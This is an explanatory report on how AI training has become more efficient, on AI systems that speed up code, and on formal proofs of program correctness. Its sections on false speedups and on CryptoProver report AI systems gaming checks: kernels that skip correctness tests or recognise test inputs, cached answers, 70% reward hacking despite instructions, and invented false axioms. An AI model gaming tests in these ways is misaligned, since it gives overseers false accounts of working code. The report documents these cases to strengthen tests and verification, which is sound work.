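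The other scale-dependent gain comes from the balance between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule under which a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that models did better with a more even division, known as the Chinchilla balance, of 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the text. The choice hardly matters at 10²⁰ FLOP. A developer using the older rule needs 3.7 times the compute at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 7 times at 10²³, according to Gundlach and colleagues' formula.

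The researchers take 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the compute of a frontier training run in 2023. At that size, they divide the total gain since the LSTM like this:

| Change | Saving | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla balance | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360× | 100% |

The total was larger in earlier versions of the paper. The abstract of the conference version gives 6,930 for 2023. The figure of over 20,000 in Ho's essay also comes from the first version, but it is for a run of 10²³ FLOP. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the researchers' own laboratory, puts the frontier of 2025 at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Ho's figure is close to the older study's 22,000, but it applies to a later date and a much larger run.

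The revised total for 2023 falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection or many small innovations could fill the gap. The gap may be larger than they say, because halving compute every eight months would give a factor of more than 90,000 over the full eleven years.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Over that range, small errors in the exponents change the estimate greatly. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Better settings might also help large LSTMs, which researchers have studied much less than transformers. The Chinchilla saving comes from published formulas, with no new training runs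 to confirm it.

How the gain divides among the changes is more certain than its total size, because the two large changes accounted for most of the logarithmic total in every test. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes an earlier study with a similar pattern. Josephson's team added three improvements that work at any scale to a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and reduced the training compute it needed by a factor of about 3.5. From the literature, they estimated that improvements that need large models reduce compute by a factor of 10 to 50 or more.

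Scale may matter even more than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues treated the saving from mixture-of-experts models as a constant factor of two, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later studies in which that saving grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold saving at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰ FLOP, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

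Savings that grow with scale also make it hard to define a rate of progress. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes imagines that developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then only made them bigger. If the transformers' advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold by 2025, a comparison with LSTMs would show tenfold algorithmic progress, although nobody had changed the algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

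Byrnes thinks this accounts for most of the eight-month halving time in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. A commenter objected that the study included many models from after 2018. If later models had been no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the formula should have shown no progress. The objection is good in principle, but the formula does not reliably separate the effects of compute from those of software.

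### Byrnes's five kinds of progress

Byrnes, who says he is not an expert on the subject, sorts the improvements into five kinds:

| Kind of progress | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Better learning algorithms | The transformer, mixture-of-experts models, better training methods | Probably less than 10× since 2018, apart from a well-configured transformer itself |
| Longer context windows (the text a model can use at once) | Forms of attention that need less memory | Probably very important, but no figure |
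| Tuning for a particular setup | Shorter numbers, better division of work between chips | Perhaps 20× over a hasty first version |
| Better data | Expert-written text, text written by AI, distillation | Important, but no overall figure |
| New kinds of training and use | Learning from human feedback, step-by-step reasoning, tools | Not really measurable as efficiency |

A commenter disputed the last row, arguing that a small model with such training can match a larger one without it, which saves compute. Byrnes replied that he was only asking whether these methods explain the published rates of progress in training efficiency.

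In his account, tuning has a limit because utilisation cannot exceed 100% and a number cannot have less than one bit, but tuning can still take a lot of work every year. If a company with 60% utilisation buys more chips, the extra communication between them might cut utilisation to 40%, and its engineers could then spend months getting back to 60%. This would make the new system 1.5 times as fast, but the company would be no more efficient than before. Counting that speedup as software progress, on top of the growth in chips, would count the same gain twice.

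A commenter on Byrnes's post, who drafted the comment with an AI model, listed published utilisation figures of 30% for a 2019 system on a single chip, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, and 38% to 43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024. These are higher than Together AI's figure of about 20%, and at these levels better code could improve utilisation by a factor of only two or three.

### The case for better data

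In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the improvement that compute doesn't explain, because most of it comes from better data. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages. Now they filter and rewrite text, pay experts for new material, and generate examples of the tasks they want a model to do. They spend billions of dollars on this, which suggests that it helps. Millidge accepts that new designs and training methods have recently begun to contribute more.

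Distillation can save a lot of compute on its own. In an early example that Ho describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself.

Byrnes thinks distillation also explains most of the fall in the cost of running models. A commenter objected that distillation is a one-time gain, after which small models should improve only as fast as the large ones they learn from. Byrnes answered that improvement in the large models is enough to keep cutting costs. If one developer distils an old model into 100 billion parameters and another distils a better, newer model into 40 billion, the two distilled models may score the same, but the second needs far fewer operations to run.

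Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of data directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public collection of text and a published recipe for building and training a model. They trained models on different combinations of text and recipe, then compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, while the same change in recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

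The two factors multiply to 44, but models with both the newest text and the newest recipe improved by only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. So the savings in compute overlap considerably, although Patel and Han found that the effects on benchmark scores were mostly independent. The choice of benchmarks also affects the results. A large collection with many scientific papers and legal opinions did worse than the older web text, probably because the benchmark questions resemble ordinary web prose.

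Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for large models. A small model has little capacity for useless text, but a large one can learn from nearly everything, and strict filtering would leave it with too little training data. Better recipes may help large models more, because many of these recipes keep big training runs from failing. The test therefore doesn't show that data drove most progress at the frontier.

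In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach, who led the *Origin* study, partly disagrees with the data explanation. OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-2 on about 100 billion tokens by going through a much smaller collection roughly ten times. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later matched the largest GPT-2 model on the HellaSwag test with fewer than 30 billion tokens of selected educational text. Part of that saving comes from training on new text instead of repeating old text. Gundlach guesses that better quality alone, for a fixed amount of text, saved a factor of only 2 to 4. He finds the data explanation more convincing for specialised benchmarks, such as difficult mathematics.

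### GPT-2 for $73

Karpathy's work also shows how the different savings combine in a single case. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 Google chips for a week. At $8 per chip-hour, that cost

32 × 168 × $8 ≈ $43,000

By early 2026, Karpathy's nanochat program could train a model that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests in three hours on eight H100s, for $73. The cost had fallen by a factor of about 600 in seven years, which Byrnes splits roughly into

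6 (hardware) × 5 (algorithms) × 2.5 (tuning) × 8 (data) = 600

Only the factor of 6 comes from a measured trend, a 30% yearly rise in computation per dollar. Byrnes chose the other three factors to show that his account could explain the total, so they are not independent evidence for it. Together, those three give a 100-fold software saving, or a little under 2-fold a year.

Gundlach did a similar calculation for an earlier replication, which cost Karpathy $672 in 2024. He starts from an original cost of $43,000 to $50,000, divides by 10 for cheaper hardware, and divides by 3 because Karpathy's run needed about a third of the operations. The result is $1,400 to $1,700, about 2.25 times what Karpathy paid. Tuning has to account for that remaining factor, which is close to Byrnes's 2.5.

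The agreement is weaker than it looks. Gundlach uses a speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H100, about twice the chip's speed on 16-bit numbers when it can't skip zeros. At the lower speed, the hardware factor would be about 5.5, close to Byrnes's 6, and tuning would have to account for a factor of about 4. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many times GPT-2 was trained on its full text. If it was 20 times instead of 10, the saving in operations would double and the factor for tuning would halve.

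The training cost fell from $672 to $73 in about two years, and little of the drop came from hardware. At Gundlach's price of $3.44 an hour, $672 pays for 195 hours on an H100, while nanochat used 24 hours. Software therefore cut the chip time about eightfold, although the two programs matched GPT-2 on different tests.

### A contest with fixed data and size

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that began in 2024. Entrants compete to train a model to a fixed loss on a fixed set of text in the least time on eight H100s. The model is the size of the smallest GPT-2, with at most about 124 million active parameters. Since the data, model size and chips stay the same, the contest measures improvements in algorithms and code.

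By early 2026 the entrants had made training roughly 30 times as efficient. Gundlach used AI models to classify the records and estimate their compute, and found that nearly all the gain came from needing fewer operations. Running the operations faster contributed only about 10%, because the first program was already well tuned.

He treats the starting point as a 2019 recipe and spreads the gain over seven years, which gives about 1.6-fold a year. Counting only the two years of the contest would give more than 5-fold a year. The lower rate is more sensible, because entrants could use everything researchers had published since 2019, but it does not measure progress in each of those years.

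The *Origin* study gives almost the same rate as the speedrun for runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP, a 155-fold saving between 2012 and 2023. But for 2019 to 2023, the years both cover, the study predicts a 2.85-fold saving, while the speedrun rate implies 6.8-fold. Gundlach suspects that the study missed some innovations and that some of the contest's tricks don't carry over to larger models. When others tried the winning methods on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the gains were similar but slightly smaller.

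### What remains on fixed hardware

A developer whose hardware is fixed can't get a gain that appears only in larger runs. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, grows 2.4-fold if training runs grow tenfold. Forethought contrasts the first version's 21,400-fold saving, at historical levels of compute, with the 155-fold saving at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the 155-fold saving comes from the switch to transformers, which is a one-time change.

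Some gains that depend on scale are still possible on fixed hardware. A large laboratory already trains models with far more than 10²³ FLOP, so if it found a design that beats the transformer only above that amount of compute, it could use the design on the chips it has. DeepSeek trained V3 with 2.8 million GPU-hours on chips weakened to comply with American export rules, while Meta used 30.8 million on stronger chips for Llama 3.1. Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most important methods work best at scale, which its smaller stock of chips could still provide.

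Improvements that work at every size, like most of those in the speedrun, need no extra hardware. Better data may not need any either, although filtering is limited because each round leaves less text. Ho points out that models improved in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than savings that grow with scale.

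## AI systems that make code run faster

Tuning code for a chip can take skilled engineers months, and AI systems now do part of this work. They could make code run faster on the chips developers already own, but the size of the speedup depends on how well engineers have already tuned the code.

### A loop of proposals and tests

Most of these systems repeat the same loop. A language model proposes a change to a program, a computer runs and scores the new version, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a well-documented example. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe these steps:

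1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a function that scores each version.
2. AlphaEvolve picks earlier versions from a database and puts them into a prompt along with their scores.
3. A language model replies with an edit, which consists of a piece of the old code and the code that should replace it.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the new version on easy tests, then on harder ones if it does well.
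5. Promising versions go into the database, and the loop returns to step 2.

Novikov and colleagues used two Gemini models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones. The models make thousands of proposals for each problem. Testing a proposal can take a few seconds, or around 100 hours of computing if the program has to train a model. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct, high-ranking programs go back into the database, but the selection also preserves some variety. Variety can help because a slower program may contain an idea that later leads to a faster one.

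A score for code speed also has to cover correctness, since otherwise a program that does nothing would win. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines the two for GPU kernels, small programs that each do one job on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Its measure, fast_p, is the percentage of kernels that are correct and more than p times as fast as a baseline. Suppose a model writes 100 kernels, of which 80 are correct. If 30 of those 80 are faster than the baseline and 10 are more than twice as fast, fast₁ is 30% and fast₂ is 10%.

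### What AlphaEvolve saved at Google

One of the kernels Google uses to train its Gemini models multiplies matrices by dividing them into blocks. The best block size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip's memory and the compiler. Experts had written a rule for choosing it, and AlphaEvolve found a better one. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from real use, gave AlphaEvolve half of them to work on, and tested the new rule on the other half. It made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The researchers consider the kernel correct by construction because the rule changes only the block sizes, not the underlying mathematics. The search took days, while engineers had needed several months. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the engineers' time as weeks.

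By Amdahl's law, a large gain on a small part of a program is a small gain overall. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 19% less time. If this saves 1% of the whole, the kernel's original share of the training time was

0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.053

or about 5%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have cut the training time by only 5%. For the invented $17 million training run, a 1% saving is worth $170,000. AlphaEvolve could save much more if it found similar gains in the other 95% of the work, but each part would need its own search and its own tests.

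AlphaEvolve also improved the way Google assigns jobs to computers in its data centres. A computer whose processors are fully occupied can't take another job, even if half its memory is free, so the free memory goes to waste. Let c be the fraction of a computer's free processor capacity that a job needs, and m the fraction of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives the computer a score of

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

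and the scheduler prefers the computer with the highest score. If the job needs half of each, the score is −3. If it needs 90% of the free processor capacity but only 10% of the free memory, the score is −10.1, because the job would leave a lot of memory with hardly any processor capacity to go with it. Google adopted the rule in all its data centres and found that it recovered 0.7% of their computing resources on average. The rule only ranks computers that the scheduler has already found suitable, so a bad score can waste capacity but can't send a job to a computer that is unable to run it.

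FlashAttention is a widely used kernel for the attention step in transformers. AlphaEvolve sped up one configuration of it by 32%, even though a compiler had already optimised the code. Novikov and colleagues checked every proposed change on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

A mathematical advance can be important and still save little computing. Applying Strassen's algorithm twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. For matrices of complex numbers, AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48, which is 2% fewer and the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

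A year later, Google DeepMind's update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reported larger gains for some outside customers. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, trained and ran its models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast. At Google, AlphaEvolve cut the data that the Spanner database writes to storage for each request by 20%. It also took two days to find better rules for managing caches, work that had previously taken people months. The update doesn't describe the customers' starting code or how they measured the gains. The customers' code was probably less well tuned than Gemini's kernels, which would explain much of the difference in gains.

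### Anthropic's 52-fold speedup

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports a much larger speedup on a test that the company gives to each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible, and the code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

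This doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its largest models for a fifty-second of the cost. Its article doesn't say how well tuned the starting code was, but utilisation gives a clue. If Claude only made the same operations run faster on the same hardware, the starting code can't have used more than

1/52 ≈ 1.9%

of the peak speed, because the final version can't exceed 100%. Large training runs already use about 20% to 40%, so the same kind of tuning could speed them up far less. The starting code could have used more than 1.9% if Claude also found ways to do fewer operations. Some of those savings might carry over to larger models, but the test can't show whether they do.

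A gain of this size is not unusual for untuned code. In Leiserson's lecture, turning on compiler optimisation and using all 18 cores made the C program 59 times as fast.

Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it is not a real-world training speedup. It considers the comparison between models more informative. Opus 4 achieved about 1.6 doublings in speed, and Mythos Preview achieved 5.7 eleven months later. Anthropic also calls Claude superhuman at this kind of work, but it doesn't say how far a person would get with a week instead of a day, or how long Claude took.

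### Comparisons with experts

Independent benchmarks show smaller gains, because they compare AI systems with experts or start from code that experts have already tuned. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains 102 cases in which a developer made real software faster, taken from 10 codebases including the data library Pandas. The AI system is given the code as it was before the developer's change, and a test script that it has to make run faster. It succeeds if its version passes the correctness checks and runs at least 95% as fast as the developer's.

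A task can have several speed tests, and the choice of average matters. Suppose a change makes one test 1,000 times as fast and another ten times slower. The geometric mean of 1,000 and 0.1 is 10, which looks like a large gain. Shetty and colleagues use the harmonic mean instead:

2 / (1/1,000 + 1/0.1) ≈ 0.2

By this measure the change makes the program slower, so one spectacular result can't hide a bad one.

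When the GSO benchmark came out in May 2025, every model succeeded on less than 5% of the tasks. GSO's winter 2025 update reported that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%. That was before Mythos Preview, so the best current models may do considerably better. The early results were much worse in faster, lower-level languages. With ten attempts at each task, OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded on 21% of the tasks that needed only Python but on 4% of those that involved other languages, such as C.

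*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) uses 498 tasks of the same kind from nine Python libraries, but measures how close the AI system's speedup comes to the expert's. If the expert makes a program 5 times as fast and the model makes it 1.2 times as fast, the model scores 1.2/5 = 0.24. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall score, 0.225, followed by GPT-5 with 0.157. LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* page lists a higher score of 0.348 for MiniMax M3 in June 2026, but MiniMax reported that score itself and the site lists no verified results.

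These scores make the models look worse than they are, because the overall score is again a harmonic mean. Suppose a model matches the expert on nine tasks and breaks the program on a tenth, which the expert made 50 times as fast. The failure counts as 1/50, and the overall score is

10 / (9 + 50) ≈ 0.17

A score of 0.225 therefore doesn't mean that a model typically achieves 22.5% of the expert's speedup. But most changes that passed the correctness tests were slower than the expert's version, and the models often added shortcuts for particular inputs where experts had restructured the code.

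For GPU kernels, the usual baseline is PyTorch, a standard library for AI programs that already contains well-tuned kernels. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, found that the original KernelBench made PyTorch look too slow. It ran PyTorch without the matrix units that modern Nvidia chips have, although a programmer can turn them on with one line of code. A kernel that used those units seemed to beat PyTorch by a wide margin, when it might only have matched what most users already get. With the matrix units on and stricter correctness tests, GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times. Its results depended on the type of task:

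| Task | Average speed compared with PyTorch | Tasks where it beat PyTorch | Tasks where it used less memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 0.90× | 52% | 82% |
| Chains of operations | 0.85× | 65% | 64% |
| Whole networks | 0.92× | 32% | 36% |

Kernels that are slower on average can still be useful, because a developer can time each one and keep PyTorch's version wherever it is faster. The test also gave the models no chance to time their code and improve it. Each model got five separate tries at every task.

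Even with such a loop, general-purpose coding agents can leave most of a chip's speed unused. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) tested six of them on 30 operations from AI systems in commercial use. The agents reached at most about 10% of the speed that the chip's arithmetic and memory bandwidth allow. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to missing specialist knowledge. They also built an agent that repeatedly measures and revises its code and can look up expert advice and reference kernels. In their own case study, it matched or beat hand-tuned production kernels.

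### False speedups

A search for higher scores can also find programs that exploit mistakes in the test without getting better at their real job. Researchers call this reward hacking. In February 2025, the start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and an evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia chips. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, quotes the company's claim of speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch.

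Users who tried the kernels soon disagreed. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* on the blog Kowatek. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, found a subtle error in Sakana's code. He added that two runs of the company's benchmark had given wildly different results, which should have been a warning. Sakana then admitted that its system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code", as Hackster reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). In a number of cases, this let the system avoid the correctness check. Sakana promised to revise its research and strengthen its tests, according to Bizety's *Cool Startup*.

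Zhang and colleagues describe a simpler exploit. ReLU, a common step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. KernelBench tested it only on random numbers between 0 and 1, for which the correct output is the same as the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the shape of the test data and returned the data unchanged. The kernel passed the correctness check with a reported speedup of 374 times.

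To catch such tricks, Zhang and colleagues also test each kernel on the original numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The fake ReLU fails on negative inputs because it returns negative numbers instead of zeros. For single operations, these tests alone cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.37 to 1.17 times PyTorch's speed.

A program can also cheat by storing its answers. Suppose a test runs a one-second calculation 100 times on the same data. If the program stores the first answer and then returns it in a thousandth of a second each time, the average falls to 0.011 seconds and the program seems 91 times as fast. Ma and colleagues' test software rejects programs that do this or that try to detect whether they are being tested. GSO added a detector for such tricks in November 2025, according to the project's GitHub page. The detector compares the AI system's change with the expert's solution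 and the tests, and GSO's leaderboard has a column for scores that penalise detected cheating.

Asking a model not to cheat does not reliably stop it. The GSO prompt, reproduced in Epoch AI's *GSO*, already includes an instruction not to over-optimise for the inputs in the test script. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a 2025 METR experiment in which a model had to speed up training code. METR told the model that researchers would use the result in their own work and asked for a solution without shortcuts, but the rate of reward hacking was still 70%.

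Hidden tests work better because the system can't tune its code to them. But they cover only the inputs somebody thought to try, while a proof can cover every input.

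## How a proof can show that a faster program is still correct

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A person or another program writes a proof that the program meets the specification for every possible input. A proof checker then confirms that each step of the proof follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule of logic. Finding a proof can take months, but checking one is mechanical, so the checker can be a small program. If the checker is sound, any proof it accepts is valid, no matter who wrote it or how they found it.

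### An optimisation that passes its tests

Suppose a program averages pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 2³² − 1, the range that fits into 32 bits. It copies both numbers into 64-bit registers (a processor's fastest storage), adds them and halves the sum. Because the inputs fit into 32 bits, a programmer removes the copying. The processor's vector instructions can now handle twice as many pairs at once, and the program still returns 15 as the average of 10 and 20.

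But the average of 3 billion and 3 billion now comes out as about 853 million. The sum, 6 billion, doesn't fit into 32 bits, so the register keeps only what remains after subtracting 2³², and the program halves that. Programmers call this integer overflow. Tests find it only if they include large numbers, and testing every pair would take 585 years at a billion pairs a second.

A proof has to show that the program meets its specification for every pair a and b in the range, which means the result always equals (a + b)/2, rounded down. To prove this for the faster program, the programmer has to show that a + b is always less than 2³². But the sum can be as large as 2³³ − 2, so the proof fails at the step where the program goes wrong. If the rest of the program keeps both inputs below 2³¹, the sum is at most 2³² − 2 and the proof succeeds. The optimisation is then safe, and the specification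 includes this limit on the inputs.

Experts make this mistake too. OpenSSL, an encryption library that many websites use, had optimised code that could overflow despite comments saying it "doesn't overflow". Slides by Erbsen and colleagues show that the first fix was also wrong. *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2019) reports that discussion of the bug ended after a later version passed about 6 billion random tests. The paper also lists 26 bugs in optimised cryptographic code, including one that a random test had at most a 1 in 54 million chance of triggering. A million random tests would have missed that bug at least 98% of the time.

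### Proving the compiler, its output or the delivered code

Compilers do much of the work of optimising programs, and a programmer can make sure that an optimisation is correct in several ways.

One way to show that a faster program is still correct is to prove the compiler itself correct. CompCert, a compiler for the C language, comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the source program. Its developers did the proof once, and it covers every program compiled with CompCert. If they wanted CompCert to shorten 64-bit additions to 32 bits, they would first have to prove that it did so only where the sums fit in 32 bits. Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues (2023) point out in *CryptOpt* that proving a whole compiler correct can take a great deal of labour.

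Translation validation checks each program a compiler produces, instead of proving the compiler itself correct. A separate program, called a validator, compares the output with the source and tries to prove that they do the same thing. It would reject the faster averaging program unless it could prove that the inputs stay below 2³¹. No validator can decide every case, so it will sometimes reject a correct optimisation, which leaves the program slower but doesn't let an error through. The validator also has to be correct. For example, Alive, which checks optimisations in the LLVM compiler system, relies on a large automatic logic solver, and a bug in the solver could make it accept a wrong program.

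With proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program sends the machine code together with a proof that it meets a specification, and the recipient checks the proof with a small program before running the code. The recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier or the supplier's compiler, which is useful if the supplier is an AI system. But the recipient has to choose the specification, because otherwise the supplier could prove something true but useless.

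People can also verify code that already exists. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* describes proofs that two routines in Amazon's cryptographic library give the same result as their specifications for every input. Google's library contains identical versions of both routines, so the proofs cover those too.

### Searching for fast cryptographic code

Two related projects, Fiat Cryptography and CryptOpt, combine proof with a search for faster code. When a browser sets up a secure connection, it does arithmetic with very large numbers, often modulo the prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19. A register holds only 64 bits, so programs split each number into pieces. Fast code for this prime uses five pieces of 51 bits, which leaves 13 bits of each register free. The program can then do several additions before it carries from one piece to the next. This saves time, but the result is correct only if no piece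 overflows its register.

In Fiat Cryptography, Erbsen and colleagues wrote general algorithms that work for numbers of any length, and proved them correct in Coq, a proof checker now named Rocq. Addition shows how such a proof works. Let a be the lowest piece of one number and A the value of the remaining pieces, and likewise b and B for the other number. With 64-bit pieces, adding piece by piece gives

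(a + b) + 2⁶⁴ × (A + B) = (a + 2⁶⁴ × A) + (b + 2⁶⁴ × B)

which is the sum of the two numbers. So if the method is right for the remaining pieces, it is right for the whole number, and by induction it is right for any length.

This proof treats the pieces as whole numbers of unlimited size, so it doesn't cover overflow. A later step works out the largest value each intermediate result can take and gives it enough space. If two inputs can each be as large as 2³¹, their sum can reach 2³², which is just too big for 32 bits, so the sum gets 64. Fiat Cryptography then produces C code for a particular prime. In 2019 this was the fastest C code known for every operation that Erbsen and colleagues tested, but hand-written assembly (code written as individual processor instructions) was still faster. An ordinary C compiler also had to translate the C code, so a bug in that compiler could still make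 the final program wrong.

CryptOpt replaces the C compiler with a random search:

1. It writes 20 different assembly versions of the same function.
2. It changes a version at random, either by moving an operation to another place where its inputs are ready, or by using a different instruction for the same operation.
3. It times the old and new versions on the actual processor, and keeps the new one if it is at least as fast.
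4. After 1,000 changes to each version, it continues with only the best one for another 180,000.

A checker then compares the final version with Fiat Cryptography's original. It runs both programs on symbols instead of numbers, so that each output becomes a formula such as X × (Y + Z) + Z² + Y. It rewrites the formulas with proven rules of algebra. One rule puts the terms of a sum into a fixed order, so (t + u) + c and (u + c) + t become the same. If the formulas for all outputs match, the two programs agree on every input. Kuepper and colleagues proved the checker correct in Coq, so this guarantee doesn't depend on the search being correct.

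The checker can be simple because the programs have no loops or branches. It checks multiplication modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19 in 0.29 seconds. The slowest function to check has almost 1,000 instructions and takes about five minutes.

Kuepper and colleagues tested CryptOpt with nine primes on eight processors. On average its code ran 1.42 times as fast as that of GCC, a standard C compiler, and 1.19 times as fast as that of Clang, another one. For one large prime, multiplication was 5% slower than with GCC. The gains were also smaller in complete cryptographic operations, measured here in processor cycles:

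| Operation | With verified CryptOpt code | Hand-written assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1 | 545,000 | 561,000 |
| Curve25519, which many secure connections use | 478,000 | 463,000 |

For Bitcoin's curve, ordinary compiled C code also took 545,000 cycles. CryptOpt found a version that took 538,000, but the checker didn't yet support it, so it has no proof. The search did best on new processors, for which experts had not yet tuned their code. According to the final abstract of *CryptOpt*, the search produced the fastest known arithmetic for both curves on Intel's 12th- and 13th-generation processors. So verified code can be as fast as expert code, and producing it takes days of computing instead of an expert's time.

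Google adopted Fiat Cryptography's code for Chrome, and Erbsen and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about half of all secure connections opened by web browsers used it. A later talk, *Fiat Cryptography A Formally Verified Compiler for Finite Field Arithmetic*, puts the share at "probably over 95%". These estimates cover Fiat Cryptography's code in general, so they don't show that browsers use CryptOpt's faster assembly.

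### Chlipala's case for proof as a source of speed

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT who worked on both projects, argues that proof can make software faster as well as safer. Engineers often reject an optimisation because they can't be sure it is correct. If a checker can verify correctness, they can try riskier ideas, including ideas from an AI model that nobody fully understands. They also learn of mistakes before anyone uses the program.

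*Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* (Chlipala, 2026) applies this to compilers. A better compiler could reduce the number of chips and data centres AI developers need. Since a compiler is a program, it can compile itself. If its developers have proved that every program it compiles behaves like that program's source code, then the compiled compiler behaves like the compiler's source code, so it is correct too. By induction, the compiler stays correct however many times it compiles itself.

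Chlipala illustrates the danger of an unverified compiler with an attack that Ken Thompson described in 1984. An attacker changes a compiler so that it adds a backdoor when it compiles a certain program, and adds the same change when it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker then removes the change from the compiler's source code. Anyone who reads the source finds nothing wrong, but the compiler keeps reproducing the attack.

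CakeML, another verified compiler, can already compile itself, but CompCert can't because it compiles C and is written in Coq's own language. Chlipala proposes a verified compiler that also searches through a huge number of alternative programs in parallel, which he presents as an unsolved research problem.

The induction guarantees correctness, but it doesn't guarantee that the compiler gets better. If a compiler always gives the same output for the same source code, compiling itself a second time produces the same program. More rounds help if the compiler searches for a limited time, because a faster compiler can try more candidates. But CryptOpt's progress was roughly logarithmic in the number of changes it tried, so each doubling of the search brought about the same gain. If that gain is 2%, the faster compiler can try 2% more candidates, which is about 3% of a doubling, and the next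 version is only 0.06% faster. Without new ideas for optimisations, the loop soon stops making progress.

How much engineers gain from a proof depends on what they are building. In cryptography, one wrong result can expose a secret. AI developers already accept some new code after testing and expert review, as Google did with AlphaEvolve's change to FlashAttention. For such code, a proof would mainly save the experts' time and catch rare errors.

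Chlipala's argument also depends on proofs being quick to produce. CryptOpt produces them quickly because its developers designed the search and the checker together. AI systems are starting to write proofs for more complicated code. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system called CryptoProver, which wrote the proofs for curve25519-dalek, a library used in the messaging app Signal, in 11.4 hours for $467. The library's own developers had reported that this work took three people five months. The comparison is not quite fair, because CryptoProver started with specifications for the library's public functions and a collection of trusted mathematical facts.

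An earlier version of CryptoProver reported that it had proved 97.1% of the library, but an audit by hand found 11 "proofs" that relied on axioms it had invented, which are statements that the checker accepts without proof. All but one of these axioms were false for some inputs. Another five proofs broke proofs elsewhere in the library. The instructions had forbidden both, but a program enforced only the rule against changing the specification, which was never broken. Sun and colleagues then made the system reject new axioms automatically. A proof checker is therefore reliable only if something also controls what the proofs may assume.

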